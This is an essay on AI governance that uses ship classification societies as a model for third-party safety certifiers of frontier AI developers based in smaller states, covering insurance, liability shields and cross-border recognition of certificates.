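# Third-party certifiers from smaller states and frontier AI safety: what ship classification shows

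## What ship certifiers do, and what it would mean to copy them for AI

A classification society is a private body that writes technical rules for ships, surveys ships against those rules and certifies those that comply. The first societies served eighteenth-century marine insurers. Today twelve societies cover nearly all of the world's merchant tonnage, and ten of them are based outside the United States and China. A Norwegian society can set the hull strength required of a ship that a Korean yard builds for a Greek owner under the Liberian flag, although the Norwegian government has no authority over the yard, the owner or the flag state.

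That reach makes the societies interesting for AI safety. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are mostly American or Chinese, and other governments have far less influence over them than the US or Chinese government does. A private certifier based elsewhere might have some influence. Several US laws and bills already provide for licensed private bodies to assess AI developers. Whether such a body could change what a company in California does if it were based in Oslo or Singapore is a separate question.

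A certifier is an organisation, separate from maker and buyer, that attests that a product or company meets a stated standard. De Bruyne's *Tort Law and the Regulation of Classification Societies* explains that certifiers supply information the public would otherwise lack, and that without them some trade would shrink or stop. In shipping, the owner pays for the certificate, while insurers, cargo owners and charterers (the firms that hire ships) rely on it instead of checking the vessel themselves. Certification, like auditing and testing, is a form of assurance, the wider business of checking claims about safety and reporting on them.

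### One ship, from drawings to suspension

Suppose the Greek owner picks DNV, the Norwegian society, for a new bulk carrier. *Classification societies* (2022), an information paper from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), to which the leading societies belong, sets out the stages the ship goes through.

The yard submits its design plans, and DNV's engineers check them against the society's published rules. The rules cover hull strength and the reliability of propulsion, steering and power generation, but generally not the number and qualifications of the crew, the choice of engine power or the life-saving equipment. Surveyors then verify at the yard that it builds what the engineers approved, visit the factories that make the steel, the engine, the generators and the castings, and attend the sea trials. If the ship passes, DNV assigns class and issues a class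 certificate, its statement that the ship meets DNV's own rules. Early societies graded ships by quality, but a modern ship is either in class or not. Owners can also apply for extra notations that show compliance with voluntary criteria.

The certificate lasts five years, and the owner keeps it only by submitting the ship to surveys that become stricter as the ship ages.

| Survey | When | What it involves |
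|---|---|---|
| Annual | Within three months either side of the certificate's anniversary date | General inspection of hull, equipment and machinery; a few hours to a few days |
| Intermediate | From three months before the second anniversary to three months after the third | Closer checks on the structure, sometimes with thickness measurements |
| Bottom | Twice in five years, no more than 36 months apart | The outside of the hull, in dry dock or afloat |
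| Renewal | Every five years | Extensive examination of structure and machinery, with ultrasonic measurement of the steel where the rules specify it; up to several weeks |

If a surveyor finds a badly corroded frame in a hold, for example, DNV attaches a condition of class, which requires a particular repair by a particular date. If the owner lets the date pass without agreeing a postponement, DNV starts the procedure for suspending class. It can also suspend class if the owner makes alterations affecting class without calling a surveyor. Suspension for a missed survey is automatic. In IACS's example, a ship with an anniversary date of 15 April may have its annual survey between 16 January and 15 July, and its class is suspended if the survey is still incomplete after 15 July.

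DNV then informs the owner and the ship's country of registration, tells the insurers if they ask, and publishes the suspension on its website and in Equasis, a shipping database. If the suspension lasts more than six months, DNV withdraws class.

A surveyor may board the ship only once in twelve months, and then examines just a sample of its structure. Between visits, the classification society depends on the owner to report damage. IACS concedes that a society may not know that there are already grounds to suspend a ship's class.

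Even IACS's own publications differ on what the certificate guarantees. *Classification Societies in a Nutshell*, a leaflet for outsiders, says the societies can "guarantee that ships sailing on our oceans today are safe". In IACS's *Annual Review 2024* (2025), the secretary general writes that a certificate guarantees neither safety nor seaworthiness, and confirms only that the ship complied with the rules at the time of the survey. The narrower account fits what surveyors do. An AI certifier would face the same temptation to let the public think its certificate guaranteed safety, when its staff had confirmed only compliance with its rules at the time of the assessment.

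### The class certificate and the statutory certificate

Besides the document it got under a private contract, the ship needs a statutory certificate, which is one required by an international convention such as the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). The flag state issues this certificate, or a classification society does so on its behalf. The flag state is the country where the owner registers the ship, in this example Liberia, and its law governs the ship.

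Many flag states lack the technical experience, staff or worldwide presence to survey their own ships. The conventions let them delegate the work to a recognised organisation, a classification society that the flag state has authorised to survey and certify ships on its behalf. Where owners register their ships helps explain the scale of delegation. According to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026), ten flags account for about 70% of the world's commercial fleet, and five of them (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) are open registers, which accept foreign owners.

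De Bruyne calls class work the private function of the societies and statutory work their public function. In principle only the statutory work is compulsory for an owner, but in practice the two overlap. SOLAS requires ships to meet the structural, mechanical and electrical requirements of a recognised society, or national standards that are equally safe. The European Union's *Directive 2009/15/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) requires member states to ensure that ships under their flags follow a recognised organisation's rules, with a narrow exception for equivalent rules. A single visit by a DNV surveyor can therefore serve both DNV's class work and Liberia's statutory work. When a ship falls out of class, the flag state generally invalidates its statutory certificates for construction and equipment. Smeele and Stevens conclude in *Classification societies and the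 public interest* that nobody can operate a vessel commercially without a class certificate.

Under port state control, countries inspect foreign ships that enter their ports and can detain them. *Port State Control*, from the UN's shipping agency, the IMO, describes these inspections as a "second line of defence" behind the flag state. Inspectors normally check the certificates and go further only if they have clear grounds for believing that the ship's condition does not match them or that the crew do not know essential procedures. A certificate that port inspectors trust therefore saves the owner time and money.

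Nine regional agreements coordinate these inspections, and the US Coast Guard runs its own system. Human Rights at Sea's *Paris MoU report highlights Maritime Labour Convention non-compliance* counts 16,474 inspections and 688 detentions in 2025 in the Paris MoU region, which covers Europe and the north Atlantic. The Paris MoU (2026) puts the detention rate at 4.18%, up from 4.03% in 2024, and adds that member countries refused access to 19 ships. These figures do not measure how often the classification societies make mistakes, because inspectors target substandard ships and find faults in fire doors and seafarers' employment contracts as well as in hulls.

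Copying only the private half of this arrangement for AI would produce certificates that developers didn't have to hold and officials never asked to see.

### How large the societies are, and where they come from

IACS had twelve members at the end of 2024. The ships they certified totalled 1,391 million gross tons, a measure of internal volume, or about 94% of the world's 1,485 million. They certified only about 78% of ships by number (57,283 of 73,148), because ships outside IACS are smaller, averaging roughly 6,000 gross tons against 24,000 for those inside. More than fifty other societies compete for the remaining ships, and Smeele and Stevens describe some of these societies as "of lesser repute".

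Lloyd's List's *Top 10 classification societies 2025* (2025) ranks IACS members by gross tonnage. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) comes first, having just overtaken DNV of Norway. ClassNK of Japan, Lloyd's Register of Britain, the China Classification Society, Bureau Veritas of France, the Korean Register and RINA of Italy follow, then the Indian and Polish registers. The other two IACS members are based in Croatia and Türkiye. ABS reports a fleet of 312 million gross tons at the end of 2025.

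The ranking supports the claim that a classification society does not need a great power behind it to set rules that shipbuilders everywhere follow. But a small home country is not necessarily an advantage, since the largest society is American and the Chinese one recently rose from sixth place to fifth. Several of the older societies also had large national fleets to help them grow, and no smaller country can offer AI certifiers a comparable home market.

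### Audit, evaluation and certification

People in AI use these words loosely, and the differences matter for what an outside body can achieve.

An auditor checks an organisation's records or conduct against stated criteria and reports the findings. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires employers who screen job applicants with certain automated tools to obtain a yearly bias audit. An independent auditor calculates how often the tool favours applicants of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The employer publishes a summary, but the law doesn't set a result that the tool must achieve to pass.

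An evaluation measures what a system can do or how it behaves. In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Among other things, they tested its abilities in biology and hacking and how well its safeguards held. They published results but did not rule on whether Anthropic should release the model.

A certifier decides whether something meets a published standard. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that Schellman, an American firm, had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. The certificate covers the company's management system and is not a finding about any particular model. The equivalent in shipping is the International Safety Management Code, under which classification societies certify a shipping company's procedures separately from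 the hulls of its ships.

Ship classification includes all of these activities. Surveyors examine records, measure steel and watch trials, and then the society decides. To copy this for AI, a certifier would have to publish rules, review a developer's plans before a large training run, have people present during development, witness tests before release and return for checks afterwards. It would also need the right to set deadlines for fixes and to suspend the certificate publicly.

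There are at least two problems with copying ship classification for AI. A ship's structure changes slowly enough for an annual visit to be useful, but a developer can alter a model or its safeguards between visits. The rule against making alterations without calling a surveyor would therefore matter much more than it does at sea. Class rules also don't cover how the crew runs the ship, and surveyors mostly check only the hull and machinery. A certifier that checked only the AI model would miss much of what keeps it safe, including who has access to it, what the company monitors, and how fast staff respond when something goes wrong.

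### What counts as a smaller state

A smaller state here means any state other than the United States and China that is not home to the parent company of a leading frontier developer. The definition has little to do with population or wealth, so Japan and India both qualify. The governments of these states have no leading domestic developer to protect, and they cannot apply their own corporate law to a leading developer's parent company.

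Norway passes easily, and it already has one of the world's leading certifiers, DNV. Singapore also passes. It is one of the ten largest flag states but has no classification society in IACS, which shows that a country can matter greatly in an industry without producing the body that certifies it. Canada passes on the judgement that Cohere, the Toronto company that trains large language models, is not among the leading developers, and France passes on the same judgement about Mistral. A reader who ranks either company higher would have to exclude its country.

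The United Kingdom counts as a smaller state, but with a reservation. Google DeepMind, a leading developer, has its headquarters in London, although its parent, Alphabet, is a Californian company. The definition goes by the parent's home country, which makes sense because the parent has the final say on budgets and releases. Still, the British government has an interest in the jobs, tax revenue and prestige that DeepMind brings, and a London certifier that refused DeepMind a certificate could expect pressure from the government.

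### Steering, as opposed to earning a badge

Steering a developer means getting it to change what it does, before or after release, in a way it otherwise would not have. The developer might delay a launch, strengthen a safeguard, run an extra round of testing or withdraw a model already in use. A certificate for things a developer was already doing helps customers see which developers do them, but it doesn't change what the developer does.

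When DNV put a condition of class on the corroded frame, it steered the Greek owner if he would otherwise have left the corrosion until the next dry-docking, but not if he had already booked the repair. The paperwork looks the same in both cases, which makes steering hard to observe. Likewise, how strongly the ISO certificate counts as evidence of steering depends entirely on what Anthropic changed to get it.

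A classification society may influence every ship it classes and almost never refuse one, because shipyards that know the rules design to them from the start. An AI certifier that rarely refuses certification could likewise be very effective or quite useless. Comparing a developer's plans from before and after the certifier published its rules would be better evidence of its influence than counting refusals. But not every change is an improvement. A developer that tunes its models to the certifier's tests and neglects risks the tests leave out may make things worse.

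### The argument in steps

The case for certifiers from smaller states then runs as follows.

1. Someone needs the certificate. An insurer, lender, customer or court treats a developer that lacks one noticeably worse than a developer that has one.
2. Authorities accept it, including authorities in the countries where the developers operate.
3. The certifier can afford to refuse it, even though frontier developers are few and each is a large client.
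4. Neither the certifier's overseers nor its standards have fallen to regulatory capture, the state in which a body meant to oversee an industry comes to serve that industry's interests.
5. Error costs the certifier something, in money, reputation or the right to go on certifying.
6. The certifier can see enough of the models, and of the company, to judge them.
7. A base in a smaller state helps with some of this, or at least does not hurt.

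If all seven premises hold, a certifier from a smaller state could steer frontier developers. Each premise can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and some can help others hold. A law that requires a certificate creates the need in premise 1 where no insurer has. The more a developer needs the certificate, the easier it is for the certifier to refuse it. Premise 6 gets less help from the others, because a certifier that cannot examine what it certifies will issue worthless certificates even if it has eager clients, official recognition and complete independence.

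Only premise 7 concerns where the certifier is based. The first six apply equally to a certifier in New York, and if one of them fails, basing the certifier in Oslo instead is unlikely to help. If only premise 7 fails, certification could still change how developers behave, but the effective certifiers would probably be American.

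## Who needs the certificate: insurers, lenders, customers and courts

No law required eighteenth-century shipowners to have their ships rated, but they came to need ratings because of how underwriters, or ship insurers, set their prices.

Suppose an underwriter insures ships worth £1,000 each for a year. Half are sound, with a 2% chance of sinking, and half are rotten, with a 10% chance. The expected loss is £20 on a sound ship and £100 on a rotten one. An underwriter who cannot tell them apart has to charge every owner about £60 to break even. The owner of a sound ship then overpays by £40, and some of these owners will go without insurance. Rotten ships then make up a larger share of the pool, and the price climbs towards £100. De Bruyne cites the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper, which described this problem in the market for "lemons", or bad used cars.

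Now suppose that someone the underwriter trusts inspects the ships and picks out the sound ones. The first owner to get a good rating pays £20 instead of £60. As more sound ships get ratings, a growing share of the unrated ones are rotten, so the underwriter charges more to insure them. The last sound ship without a rating costs its owner £100 to insure, so a rating would save him £80, twice what it saved the first owner. The rating is still voluntary, but few owners of sound ships can afford to go without it.

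Certification works only if somebody with money at stake charges the unrated ship more or turns it away. Underwriters did this in shipping, and they set up most of the early classification societies themselves.

### Who founded the registers, and who paid for them

London underwriters and merchants who met at Edward Lloyd's coffee house founded the first classification society, the Society for the Registry of Shipping, in 1760. The University of Oxford case study *The "A1" Reputation of the Lloyd's Register of Shipping* describes it as largely an arm of the underwriters, who held almost all eleven seats on its committee. Its surveyors graded each hull with a letter and each ship's equipment with a number, so the best ships were rated A1. According to Lloyd's Register's *Brief history*, subscriptions to the annual Register Book paid for the surveyors. Shipbuilders paid nothing for a listing.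 At first only members could read the book, and the society fined subscribers who showed it to anyone else.

Shipowners resented a secret book that affected what they paid for insurance, and they had a stronger reason to complain after 1797, when the society adopted rules that favoured ships built in London. A London ship could stay in the first class for thirteen years, but an identical ship from another British port could stay for only eight. Those other ports built more than 40% of new ships that year. In 1799 a rival society began publishing its own register, which people called the Red Book or Shipowners' Register to distinguish it from the underwriters' Green Book.

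The evidence that the owners simply wanted more lenient ratings is weak. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Researching the earliest Register of Ships* calls the rule an arbitrary discrimination in favour of ships built on the Thames, and the rival society's members included merchants and underwriters as well as owners. Historians also have little to go on, because the original society's administrative records have disappeared, reputedly in a fire at the Royal Exchange in 1838 (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2025). But underwriters clearly wanted ratings as private information that helped them set premiums and catch fraud, while owners wanted a grade they could show to customers and a say in the rules behind it.

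Competition between the registers made both worse. In 1800 the Green Book had 233 subscribers and the Red Book 125, and most ships appeared in both. Critics complained that standards varied from port to port and that neither society supervised its surveyors properly. By 1833 the numbers had fallen to 163 and 75, and both societies were close to bankruptcy. They merged in 1834 as Lloyd's Register of British and Foreign Shipping, with a committee of eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners. The new register attracted 721 subscribers, three times the combined total of the year before. Some of that increase may have come from the lower fee rather than greater trust, since the merged society charged three guineas a year and the underwriters had charged ten.

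In an 1878 dispute, the owners of a steamer sued the merged society for suspending their ship's classification, and lost. The judge held that the society's chief duty was "not to shipowners, but to the public who employ ships".

On the continent, too, the first customers were insurers. Storms in 1821 caused some 2,000 shipwrecks and bankrupted most of the insurers affected, according to Bureau Veritas' *Our history*. Two underwriters and an insurance broker founded Bureau Veritas in Antwerp in 1828 to tell underwriters what premiums others charged elsewhere and how reliable particular ships were. The firm published its first register the following year, covering 10,000 ships, and soon moved to Paris.

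Norway's mutual marine insurance clubs founded Det Norske Veritas (DNV) in 1864 because they wanted uniform rules for judging each ship's risk. Until then, Norwegian owners had relied on certificates from Lloyd's Register or Bureau Veritas. *150 years of visualizing the invisible* (2014), a history in the German shipping magazine *Hansa*, says DNV more than quadrupled its classed tonnage between 1865 and the 1870s, although insurers and merchants in South America and the West Indies were slow to accept its certificates. DNV stopped depending on the clubs in 1907.

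Germanischer Lloyd, which about 600 shipowners, shipbuilders and insurers founded in Hamburg in 1867, offers a rough comparison with DNV. It had less support among underwriters than DNV did, and Hamburg kept using Bureau Veritas. It lost money almost every year in the 1880s until the imperial government stepped in. An economic depression and the decline of sailing ships also hurt it, so the difference in insurers' support cannot explain everything. Still, DNV, whose founders needed its ratings for their own business, had the easier start.

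### What a shipowner loses along with class

Today the shipowner pays for classification, and many parties besides insurers insist on it. If the Greek owner of the bulk carrier with the corroded frame misses the repair deadline and DNV suspends the ship's class, he has trouble with nearly everyone he does business with.

The owner loses his liability insurance first. Gard, a Norwegian mutual, insures shipowners against claims for spills, collisions and injuries. Its *Conditions of cover* require every ship to stay in class with a society Gard approves, normally a member of IACS. If the society suspends class, Gard's cover for that ship ends automatically unless Gard decides otherwise. The owner also has to make the repairs the society requires on time, and cannot recover for any claim that arises while he is in breach. If a crane injures a docker during the breach, Gard can refuse to pay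 even though the corroded frame had nothing to do with the accident.

Gard also makes it hard for shipowners to escape a strict classification society by switching to a lenient one. An owner who switches must tell Gard immediately, list every repair the old society had demanded, and let Gard see the old society's records. Gard does not cover claims that arise after a switch to a society it has not approved.

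Hull insurers, who cover damage to the ship itself, commonly set similar terms. A standard clause for cargo insurers, the International Underwriting Association's *Institute Classification Clause* (2001), limits their agreed rates to cargo on ships classed with an IACS member or associate, with an exception for some national coastal trade. A shipowner's customers therefore have their own reason to avoid ships that don't meet this condition. De Bruyne notes that charterers often ask for confirmation of class before they hire a ship.

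Banks make classification a condition of their loans. Agreements involving the shipping company Seanergy, which Law Insider's *Common use of Repair and classification Clause in Contracts* reproduces, require the highest class with an IACS member acceptable to the lender, and no overdue repairs. If a ship loses its class, its flag state's statutory certificates generally lapse too, and port inspectors can detain it. Gard warns its members that a missing class certificate may also weaken a shipowner's defence in court.

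None of these parties has to judge the frame for itself, and each relies partly on the others. The United States and its European allies showed the power of this arrangement in 2012, when they cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude, though the tankers were no less seaworthy than before. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, nearly all major oil terminals require that insurance, so the tankers could not unload and Iran's exports fell sharply. Because governments cut off the insurance, the episode is better evidence of how much ships depend on cover than of what insurers would do on their own.

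### The same links in AI

Each of these parties has a possible counterpart in AI, but few of the counterparts ask for a safety certificate yet.

| In shipping | Counterpart in AI | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability and hull insurers require class | An insurer covers a developer only if it holds a certificate | Forming for sellers of AI agents; missing for frontier developers |
| Cargo insurers' standard rates assume class | An insurer charges businesses less if they use a certified model | Missing |
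| Banks write class into loans | A lender requires a safety certificate | Missing as a standard term |
| Charterers ask for class | Large customers ask AI suppliers for certificates | Exists for proof of insurance; forming for safety |
| Lack of class weakens a defence in court | A certificate strengthens one | Forming, through Connecticut's pilot |
| Registries and ports turn away uncertified ships | A government requires certification | Proposed in Congress for the largest developers |

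Insurance is furthest from the shipping pattern. Most business policies predate the spread of generative AI, and insurers and policyholders generally treat them as covering AI losses. CSIS reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from future policies, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests, a figure from the news site The Information. Insurers with approval may still choose not to exclude AI, but *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) finds that exclusions are already spreading through general liability and professional policies. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market with no clear standard, in which most insurers' policies did not mention AI.

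Marine insurers offer cover on condition that the ship is in class, so a class certificate helps the owner get insured. AI certifiers can't offer policyholders the same benefit if an insurer excludes AI regardless of the precautions they take.

Generative AI fails three standard tests of insurability, according to CSIS, which draws on an assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body. Insurers don't know how often losses will occur or how large the worst could be. They cannot see which models a policyholder uses or whether its safeguards exist. And one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. A certifier could help most by providing the information about models and safeguards, so CSIS recommends that governments license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI developers.

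Insurers may not be able to get the same information from their existing cybersecurity questionnaires. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), an article on the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally, reports that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally has a commercial interest, since her new company aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risks.

A few specialists do offer cover. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself, and Beazley's underwriters ask about a client's AI governance before agreeing to insure the client. Limits on such policies reach only $25–50 million per client.

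The closest equivalent to ship classification is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, combines certification against the standard with insurance. *AIUC $40m*, a consultant's note (Neely, 2026), reports that the company has raised $40 million, and lists jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), false answers and data leaks as the kind of risk an underwriter would price. According to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), such start-ups are appearing because young companies sell AI products to large businesses that cannot judge them, and a certificate backed by insurance helps them sell.

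This works like the underwriters' register, but it covers the company selling the agent. The frontier developer whose model the agent runs on does not need a certificate for the sale to go through. An insurer that pays out at most $50 million also has little financial reason to care whether a loss comes to $1 billion or $100 billion. A certifier working for such insurers will probably look harder at data leaks than at whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

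Even where insurers do offer cover, people disagree about whether they make their clients safer. Trout, who works at AIUC but did the research before joining it, argues that they can, and points to nuclear power. By the 1970s insurers put the rate of serious reactor incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while the latest government report had estimated one in 20,000. Trout is answering the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that rewards safety. Trout concedes to them that after some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Nuclear power is also a favourable example for Trout's argument, because the insurers' inspections supplemented the government's.

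### Customers and courts

Large customers could demand certificates without waiting for insurers. CSIS notes that businesses already routinely refuse suppliers who cannot prove that they have the relevant insurance. Anthropic has obtained an ISO certificate for its management system, which suggests that it expects customers to value such documents. Lenders could make similar demands, but they would have to specify in the loan agreement whose certificates they accept, and AI has no equivalent of IACS membership to use as the criterion.

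A customer may prefer a promise of payment to a certificate. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. A customer with such a promise has less reason to ask how safe the model is, provided the company can pay. But CSIS finds that AI suppliers also cap their liability to shift the remaining risk onto business customers. These customers have the most to gain from a certificate.

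Legislators have tried to create demand by changing what happens in court, drawing on two theories. In the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", governments license private regulators and require AI developers to buy oversight from one of their choice. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary system. A private body would check that developers who opt in meet a heightened standard of care, and in return those developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) over customers' misuse of their models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that has since turned the idea into model legislation.

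California's SB 813, which Fathom supported, followed Ball's approach. It would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of a private body that the state attorney general had accredited. The bill failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut has gone further than any other state, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. A law passed in spring 2026 lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot. Their certificates would help a company in court but not shield it completely. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

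The more developers fear lawsuits, the more demand a liability shield such as Ball's would create for certificates. CSIS cites a count by Testudo, an AI insurance start-up, in which cumulative US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But the shield would not cover many of these lawsuits. It would protect developers against claims over customers' misuse, so it would not have reduced Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, for example.

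Unlike a marine insurer's discount, a legal shield reduces developers' fear of being sued, which gives them less reason to be careful. The shield therefore improves safety only if the certifier demands more than the courts would have. Connecticut's partial protection weakens that incentive less, but it also gives developers less reason to apply for certification.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among those converging on independent verification. Fathom advocates for such verification, and a developer can support it in principle long before delaying a product to get a certificate.

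### A developer that can pay its own way

Voluntary certification is hardest to achieve when a developer is rich enough to insure itself and its customers will not wait. Google comes close to meeting both conditions. Trout notes that Google and Microsoft already use captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive depends too much on its parent to check it effectively, so no outside underwriter is in a position to ask Google for a certificate.

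OpenAI and Anthropic are in a similar position because they cannot buy enough insurance. CSIS puts OpenAI's cover at about $300 million. It says Anthropic is paying its copyright settlement from its own funds, and a specialist policy with a $50 million limit would have covered about 3% of the bill. Anthropic's prospectus warns that a catastrophe could exceed what the insurance industry can cover. A discount on so little cover is unlikely to change when a developer releases a model.

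Even a shipowner rich enough to replace a lost ship needs class, because oil terminals will not let an uninsured tanker dock and insurers will not cover an unclassed one. Frontier developers face no such barrier, so the pressure to get certified would have to come from their customers. A charterer who rejects an unclassed ship can hire another, but a bank that rejects the most capable model for lack of a certificate has only a few alternatives, and perhaps none of those is certified either. If one leading developer got certified and its model was about as good as the others, the bank would give up little by insisting on a certificate. Customers could then begin to reject the remaining developers as charterers reject unclassed ships.

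The time an assessment takes may matter more to a developer than the fee. Suppose a certificate would save a developer $200 million in expected legal costs over a model's life, and each week of delay would lose it $75 million in sales. The developer would accept a two-week assessment, which would lose it $150 million, but not a four-week one, which would lose it $300 million. Classification societies largely avoid this problem because they survey the ship as the yard builds it, so the certificate can be ready at delivery. If an AI certifier started only when the model was finished, pressure from customers who wanted the model sooner would give the developer a reason to skip certification.

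Trout proposes a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. Frontier developers would insure one another, so each would have a financial interest in how careful the others were. Norway's clubs show that the members of a mutual can want strict, uniform rules enough to found a certifier. But those clubs spread the risk across many shipowners, and a handful of developers would struggle to absorb one very large loss. Trout accepts that the government might have to make cover compulsory if the developers did not cooperate.

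Pressure could also come from the insurers of the developers' customers. Trout observes that a fire insurer covering a whole neighbourhood gains more from fireproofing one house than the homeowner does, because the neighbours' houses are safer too. An insurer with thousands of policyholders who all use the same model has a similar interest in that model's safety. It could charge them less if the developer held a certificate, as cargo insurers reserve their standard rates for classed ships. Even Google would then face pressure from its customers to get certified. But insurers would first need to know which models their policyholders use, and at present they mostly cannot find out.

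## Whose certificates count in another country

If a bank in Singapore decides to buy AI only from certified developers, it has to choose which certifiers to trust. A port inspector in Rotterdam checking a Liberian ship's papers doesn't have to make that choice, because a treaty requires him to accept a certificate that a Norwegian classification society issued on Liberia's behalf.

Recognition means that an authority or a buyer relies on a certificate, for example by letting a ship into port or signing a contract without repeating the inspection. A certifier can gain recognition abroad in four ways. Under direct authorisation, a state appoints the certifier to do work that the state's law requires. Under accreditation, a higher body formally confirms that the certifier is competent and impartial, judged against a common standard. Under mutual recognition, one jurisdiction agrees to accept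 certificates issued under another's system. Private buyers can also accept a certificate simply because they trust the firm that issued it.

| Form of recognition | Who decides | In shipping | In frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct authorisation | A government | Liberia lets DNV issue its statutory certificates | Connecticut's pilot; proposed in Congress |
| Accreditation | A national accreditation body | Accredited auditors check the societies' quality systems | Certificates for management systems only |
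| Mutual recognition | Governments, by agreement | SOLAS countries accept one another's certificates | None for frontier models |
| Private acceptance | Insurers, lenders, customers | Gard insists on class with a society it approves | Companies choose their own auditors |

### How a Norwegian certificate reaches Rotterdam

Before DNV can issue statutory certificates for the Greek owner's bulk carrier, Liberia must confirm that DNV is competent and sign a written agreement with it. The IMO's Code for Recognized Organizations, binding since 2015, governs both steps. The flag state checks that the society has enough staff and experience, runs a quality system that outsiders audit, and is independent of the firms that build and operate the ships. The agreement sets out which certificates the society may issue, what it must report, who is liable for mistakes and how either side can end the agreement.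 Many flag states delegate routine certificates but decide on exemptions themselves.

SOLAS requires a flag state such as Liberia to give the classification society at least the power to demand repairs and to inspect the ship if a port state asks. Liberia remains responsible for the quality of the survey.

SOLAS also requires each member country to accept certificates issued under the authority of any other. The inspector in Rotterdam therefore accepts DNV's certificate because it is legally Liberia's, regardless of Norway's relations with the Netherlands. One small flag state can thus give a certifier from another small country nearly worldwide reach. Frontier AI has no such treaty, so if Liberia authorised a Norwegian firm to certify AI models, no other country would have to recognise the certificates.

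Some governments also protect their own certifiers. Section 3316 of US Code title 46 lets the government delegate work on American ships to a foreign society only if the society's home country gives ABS the same access to its ships. The foreign society must also have offices and keep records in the United States. The EU's 2009 directive lets member states ask for reciprocal treatment before they use a society from outside the EU.

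### What the EU requires of a classification society

Under Regulation 391/2009, a classification society needs two approvals to work for an EU flag state. The European Commission must first recognise the society at a member state's request, and the flag state can then authorise it. The society must publish its register of ships, apply its own comprehensive rules and employ enough technical staff for the fleet it classes. Shipowners and shipbuilders may not control it, and it may not depend substantially on one company for its revenue. The Commission has recognised foreign societies, including American, Japanese and Chinese ones.

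The Commission can limit recognition to certain types or sizes of ship. The same idea would suit AI, since a firm that is good at testing whether a model can hack may know little about biology.

The Commission and the member state that proposed a society reassess it together at least every two years. Inspectors visit the society's offices and can examine ships in service or under construction. The assessment also takes port inspection records into account. For serious or repeated failures, the Commission can fine a society up to 5% of its average annual turnover from the work that the regulation covers. It can withdraw recognition if the failures threaten safety, or if the society obstructs its assessments or tries to insure itself against the fines.

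A society can also lose recognition because of what its government does. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, both the EU and IACS dropped the state-owned Russian Maritime Register of Shipping for reasons unrelated to the quality of its surveys. Any AI certifier that depends on foreign recognition runs a similar risk, although the governments of Norway and Singapore are much less likely than Russia's to cause such a loss.

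### Where mutual recognition stops for software

IT security is a closer comparison to AI than shipping is. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls and smart cards. The manufacturer pays a licensed laboratory to evaluate the product, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. About thirty countries accept these certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Norway, Singapore and the United States all issue them, so a firewall certified in Norway doesn't need a second evaluation to count as certified in the United States. The countries also examine one another's certification bodies periodically.

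But the arrangement covers only fairly shallow evaluations. The standard has seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, and each requires more evidence than the one below. The participants at first recognised certificates up to EAL4, but since revising the arrangement in 2014 they have generally recognised them only up to EAL2. They recognise certificates up to EAL4 only for products covered by a collaborative protection profile, which is a set of requirements and test methods the participants wrote together. A certificate at a higher level still counts abroad, but only up to the limit.

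EAL4 is also the lowest level at which evaluators must examine source code. Below it, they work mainly from design documents and tests. Mutual recognition therefore tends to stop where the result begins to depend heavily on the evaluator's skill, unless the countries have agreed on methods in advance. A group of European countries that includes Norway recognised one another's certificates at much higher levels for smart cards, which their laboratories know well.

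Much of an AI certifier's testing would depend even more on skill. For example, the result of a test for whether a model could help someone make a pathogen depends partly on how good the testers are at getting dangerous answers out of it. Governments would probably accept one another's results first for narrow tests that any competent laboratory can repeat. They might never accept them for the gravest risks, since the arrangement already lets a country decline a foreign certificate for a product that will protect classified information.

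Shipping shows that detailed technical judgements made in one country can be accepted in another. But the classification societies had long experience of one another's work, and in 2006 IACS introduced common structural rules for tankers and bulk carriers. AI evaluators don't yet have equivalent common rules.

### The White House accord

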